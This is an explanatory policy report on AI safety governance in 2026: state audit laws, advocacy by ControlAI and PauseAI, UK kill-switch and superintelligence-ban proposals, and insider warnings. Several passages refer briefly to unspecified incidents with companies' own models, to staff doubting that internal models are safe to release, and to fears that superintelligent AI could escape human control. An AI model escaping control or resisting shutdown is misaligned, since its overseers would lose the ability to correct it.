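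Illinois went further than California in July. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported this law too. Governor JB Pritzker justified it by saying the federal government was "unwilling to step in" (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

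Virginia has so far ordered only a study. Under HB 797, a legislative commission will recommend how the state might license independent verification organizations, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists Virginia, Illinois and California as the states that enacted measures of this kind in 2026. It omits Connecticut, where lawmakers considered a pilot scheme. The coalition advised lawmakers on several of these bills, so it isn't a neutral observer.

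A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require the most frequent checks. In September, Anthropic supported it and OpenAI preferred a narrower version.

| State | Must developers hire an outsider? | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | Compliance with state law, or an AI system's risks |
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whether the developer follows its own safety plan |
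| Massachusetts (proposed) | Yes, every four months | The models themselves |
| Virginia | No, but the state is studying licences for IVOs | Not yet decided |

In Illinois's audits, as in certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the company writes much of what the auditor will check. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to delay release if the results are bad. Another promises only to "consider" such tests. The second developer could pass its audit easily and still release the more dangerous model. An audit would be useful for catching a developer that breaks its promises, but it might also lead developers' lawyers to write weaker ones.

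### Is Illinois asking for a profession that doesn't exist?

James and Chase Malackowski, in an article republished by The Korea Times, welcome the Illinois law but ask who will do the audits. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, to have shown competence, including experience with people who understand frontier AI safety, and to share no financial interest with the developer. It doesn't create a licence or registry for auditors, or a board that can discipline them. The Malackowskis argue that accounting firms know how to audit but lack the technical expertise, and that specialised evaluators can test models but don't normally certify that a company has followed a rule. They run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a new auditing profession.

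Their objection is convincing for some parts of an audit. An accountant could use ordinary auditing methods to check on the developer that promised to test every model for help with biological weapons, by comparing the dates of the tests and the releases, reading the records and interviewing the staff who approved them. But judging whether the tests were hard enough would take a specialist. Specialists still have no agreed methods for this, and a licence would not provide them.

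The law appears to allow a mixed team, since it calls for experience with technical experts but doesn't require every auditor to be one. Such teams are already forming. Accounting firms work with AIUC to audit AI agents, and evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. The Malackowskis say that many evaluators have research relationships with the developers and that the law forbids this. But by their own description, the law forbids a shared financial interest, which is different from working together on research. An evaluator such as METR, which accepts no payment from developers, might qualify, although Illinois may have to decide whether free access to models counts.

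The shortage of auditors may also be less serious than it sounds. The chairs of Europe's code of practice expected its safety chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies. If Illinois's definition covers a similar number, the state will need only 5 to 15 audits a year. The difficulty will be finding teams that haven't recently worked for the developer they would audit.

The Malackowskis themselves point out that the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped build the modern auditing profession. Demand for audits can therefore come before the profession, and Illinois has given people more than a year to prepare. But demand alone produced weak results in New York City, where employers could hire an auditor to calculate a few ratios and few people checked whether employers had done so.

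Illinois has no official list of qualified auditors. California's IVO criteria are due at the start of May 2027 and its registry at the start of December 2027, so Illinois developers could choose auditors who meet the criteria. The Illinois qualification rules, as the Malackowskis describe them, wouldn't require this. California's registration rules probably wouldn't apply to the Illinois audits either, because they cover audits of compliance with California's laws.

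## Outside campaigners and insiders in AI safety

Fathom accepted a much weaker California law than the one it first sponsored. ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, North America and Germany, has raised its demands. It began by asking British politicians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI. It now wants governments everywhere to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control.

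Fathom followed an inside strategy, which means working within institutions to change them. An outside strategy means putting public pressure on them through campaigns, protests or the press. People who worry about AI disagree about which works better, and many use some of both.

### Whom should AI safety advocates try to persuade?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research spends most of his time on cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt. He calls people who do this moderates, and people who demand costly restrictions radicals. He argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that moderates have to think more carefully because their audience knows the subject. Company staff notice if he bluffs, and they can tell him which step failed if they reject an argument. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them, whereas a politician who only sounds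 sympathetic may fool a campaigner.

Shlegeris says this doesn't prove that moderates have the right strategy. He agrees that working with company staff can make people too friendly to the companies, and he sees substantial risks in taking a job at one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, objected in the comments that moderates drift towards whatever sounds reasonable. His example was work at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which in 2021 put the likely arrival of human-level AI around 2050. Another reader replied that someone can use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs. This is a fair defence of Shlegeris, but it holds only if years of friendly meetings don't change what a person believes.

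Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, made the case for public advocacy in 2023. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the development of frontier models until it is safe to continue. Elmore argued that AI safety was neglecting half the available strategies. Politicians respond to voters, and companies make concessions when refusing would hurt them more. She wanted developers to have to prove their models were safe, instead of leaving critics to prove they were dangerous.

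Elmore predicted that under enough public pressure, AI companies might beg outsiders to evaluate them. Something like this happened in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators. But the promises followed incidents that summer with the companies' own models, so campaigners can claim only part of the credit. Elmore also saw a danger in campaigning publicly. She wrote that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents might reject it overnight.

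Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers, blames the AI safety field's concern for respectability for the fact that hardly anyone told lawmakers what the field feared. Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, says policy experts had warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction or superintelligence, and some advised him to discuss current issues instead. Each group had a defensible reason to talk about something else, but Alfour considers this dishonest as well as ineffective. In his experience, most lawmakers had never heard the argument, and once they had, persuading them was "literally the easiest step".

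By then 112 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, so the experts were wrong about what politicians would sign. The signatures are much weaker evidence for Alfour's other claim, that testing models and similar technical work is a distraction. One critic noticed that a speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who supports ControlAI, relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

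### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. Leticia García Martínez led its meetings with lawmakers, which she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, of which 140 were first briefings. About 42% of those were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

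At the end of a briefing, she asked for support for a four-sentence statement. It notes that Nobel Prize winners and AI companies' chief executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligence would compromise national and global security. Its supporters ask Britain to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing their colleagues.

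By May 5, 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, and roughly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. These figures come from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by two members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose this conflict of interest and compare the campaign with eight others, including these three:

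| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time | Staff working on Parliament | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, of whom about 46 were MPs | 16 months | About 3 | Debates, an amendment and a bill |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on leaving the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3 to 5 | Contributed to the 2016 referendum |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5½ years | 1 to 2 | No law yet |
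| The Big Ask, for binding climate targets | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10 to 20 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

lgonza and the co-author calculate that ControlAI recruited 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly more than the People's Pledge. That rate counts from December 2024. If the campaign began with García Martínez's first briefings in September, the rate falls to about 75. It also includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs, ControlAI gained about 35 a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. But the People's Pledge had experienced political insiders, a sympathetic press and a cause that most voters already supported. For three people starting with an unfamiliar subject, ControlAI's result is still impressive.

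It is less clear how much a signature means. The critic of Alfour's essay looked up five of the MPs who had signed by February and found that only Lake had said anything publicly about superintelligence. Supporters also want different things. People who want Britain to build more AI can sign a call for binding regulation, as can people who want to stop the most advanced AI. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026) that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

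ControlAI has since expanded abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (2026) says that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

### What the British government did

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. A peer proposed a similar "kill switch" in the House of Lords in September. The government refused. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". That is true, but it doesn't address the case for stopping a system running in a British data centre.

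On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". This wording is almost identical to the opening of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the group had drafted with parliamentary lawyers. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would stall.

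On November 18 a Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's AI rules, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems. The next day Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

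By the end of the month, Burnham had changed his tone and taken up the campaigners' forum without accepting their proposed ban. He told MPs on November 30 that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year, which he hopes will end with a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

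ControlAI can claim at most part of the credit for this. The AI minister's statement to Parliament on September 7, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), responded to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. Burnham based his warning on the institute's judgement. AI companies also had far more access to ministers than ControlAI did. Between late 2024 and late 2025, industry representatives outnumbered others by nearly nine to one in AI meetings at the technology department. ControlAI's most plausible achievement is that Parliament already had a draft bill, and dozens of members who understood it, when the incidents happened. Security hackers were similarly prepared when companies suddenly wanted their expertise.

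### PauseAI and the missing safety report

PauseAI's British branch chose a narrower target. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Commitment I was to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. Commitment VIII was to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in the assessment.

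Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had published no account of the model's safety tests. Google had labelled the release experimental, although anyone could use the model. Google published a short model card in April and amended it on April 28 to mention unnamed "third party external testers".

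PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind, and its members wrote to their MPs. On August 29 it published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. The letter now lists 63 parliamentarians. PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of commitment I by reporting so late. It said Google had explicitly broken commitment VIII because the company would not say, even when reporters asked, whether governments had tested the model.

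The charge about commitment VIII is stronger, because Google had promised to explain and then declined to. The charge about commitment I is harder to prove, because Google could have tested the model thoroughly without publishing the results. Google also answered the question it had avoided, telling TIME, which first reported the letter, that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release. It maintained that it was keeping its commitments.

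The model card appeared months before the letter, so the journalists deserve more credit for it than the parliamentarians. Google's later behaviour is more encouraging for the campaign. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the institute early access, and it named three outside firms that had assessed the model. Google hasn't said that PauseAI influenced this, and other developers already named their testers. The campaign still shows that a written promise is useful, even a voluntary one, because PauseAI only had to prove that Google hadn't kept its promise, not that Gemini was dangerous.

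### Do radicals help moderates?

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals change how people see its moderates. The effect can help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by discrediting the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Their two online experiments in 2022 involved 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied how radical the other group's tactics and demands were. When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people found the moderate group less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

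In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect in a real campaign. The climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. A polling company questioned about 1,400 British adults before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase of fewer than 40 people in the sample. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, and a UN climate summit was taking place at the same time, so the protests may not explain the whole increase.

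Nobody appears to have published a similar test with AI groups, and the result may not carry over. Most British adults had heard of Friends of the Earth long before the protests, but few could name a moderate AI safety organisation that might benefit from the contrast. The effect might be stronger among politicians and company staff, who know the groups. In Parliament, however, PauseAI hasn't been treated as a fringe group. Two prominent peers, Beeban Kidron and Des Browne, support both its letter and ControlAI's statement. PauseAI also holds conferences with the officials it wants to influence. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that at one of them Brando Benifei, an architect of the EU's AI Act, argued that Europe's code of practice could be extended to AI that companies use internally.

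After an attack on an AI company leader in 2026, reporters found that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. The suspect used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a fictional war against thinking machines. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated the attack, while AI safety insiders condemned it. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

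In the experiments, participants could see that the radicals and the moderates were separate groups. The Discord messages made that separation less clear, because they let opponents connect the suspect with an organisation that rejects violence. The attack also shifted part of the debate from AI companies' conduct to whether their critics were inciting people. It didn't stop politicians from working with campaigners, as the British letter and bill of September show. But a group that tells people they may soon be killed has a particular duty to give those it frightens something lawful to do.

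### Warnings from inside the companies

Campaigners became harder to dismiss once people building AI were saying similar things. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to pace themselves, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that nobody can now easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry.

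That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. LBC reported his warning that AI developers sincerely think AI might kill everyone this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him up. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

These statements are persuasive because the speakers know the technology and had something to lose, but they are limited as evidence. Hubinger's 10% is a judgement that no inspector could re-measure. The same is true of Axios's November 24 report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Readers could not tell how many employees that meant or what tests they had seen. Both companies still responded to the report. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow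 its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Employees with more specific evidence may lack legal protection if they report it, because American whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report crimes or breaches of particular rules, and building a dangerous AI model may be neither. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing laws didn't cover AI developers. California has since protected some employees who report catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Office accepts confidential reports. The Commons committee lists whistleblower protection among Britain's ten gaps. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection might win the large majorities needed to override a presidential veto. That takes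 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

Companies can also keep findings private without punishing anyone. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after journalists revealed it. Some secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders who see only the published papers can't tell whether a company found no problem or chose not to report one.

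### How critics and insiders use each other's work

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, used it to argue for a ban on superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti quotes Coxon's warning but rejects the slowdown that company leaders had proposed, arguing that it would only postpone the danger. Coxon supplied knowledge of what people at Anthropic believed, which ControlAI could not get from outside, and ControlAI supplied lawmakers who were ready to listen. But the insider loses control over the message, and an employee who wants a slower pace may hesitate to speak if campaigners will use the statement to demand a ban.

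Critics help insiders too. A safety researcher who wants more time for testing has a better chance of getting it if managers expect hostile questions about a rushed release. After the controversy over Gemini 2.5, someone at Google who wanted to name the outside testers could point to a letter from 63 parliamentarians. This works only if the company can satisfy the critics by taking a specific step, because critics who would condemn any release give managers no reason to make a safer one.

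Pressure also has to reach someone who can act on it. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI they agreed with the group but could not act without public support, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. PauseAI concludes that politicians need voters who care about the issue. García Martínez had the opposite problem when a British parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises practical steps earlier in her briefings.

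Moderates are most useful for supplying drafts that a government might accept. By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None includes the worldwide halt that PauseAI wants, but all go well beyond the voluntary promises made in Seoul. The White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

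Draft laws fail when the people writing them want a law so badly that they stop caring what it says. García Martínez compares policy to a building and advises campaigners to give up a windowsill but never a wall. Fathom's critics would say that Fathom gave up a wall when California's verification scheme became voluntary. Radicals can guard against this by saying publicly what a weakened bill has lost, but only if they have read it closely enough to know. Shlegeris complains that many campaigners care little about such details, which would make this harder for them to do.

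### Do business customers listen to critics?

Critics have tried to reach AI companies' customers by grading the companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which independent experts give each company a letter grade. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superintelligent AI under control. SaferAI publishes similar ratings.

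These ratings have an advantage over certificates because a company can't avoid a bad grade by declining to apply, and it doesn't pay its graders. This avoids the conflict of interest that ruined TRUSTe's privacy seal. But the graders rely on public documents and on what companies choose to tell them. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on AI, so a company with a poor grade can easily accuse it of bias.

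Enterprise buyers show little sign of using the grades. Synthesia's customers, for example, wanted to see audited controls. If a bank is choosing between three vendors whose systems for answering complaints all use the same developer's model, the developer's grade can't help it choose because the grade is the same for all three. Even if the models differ, a grade for preventing catastrophe doesn't measure how often the bank's customers will get a wrong answer.

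Nobody seems to have tested whether the grades affect sales. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by asking a group of purchasing officers to rank the same vendors and showing the grades to a random half of them. If the grades made no difference, critics would do better to work on the questions buyers already ask. For instance, buyers could use a vendor questionnaire to ask whether the developer of the underlying model published its safety tests before release and named the outsiders who took part. Google would have had to answer no for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a purchasing officer could have recorded that answer without having an opinion about superintelligence.
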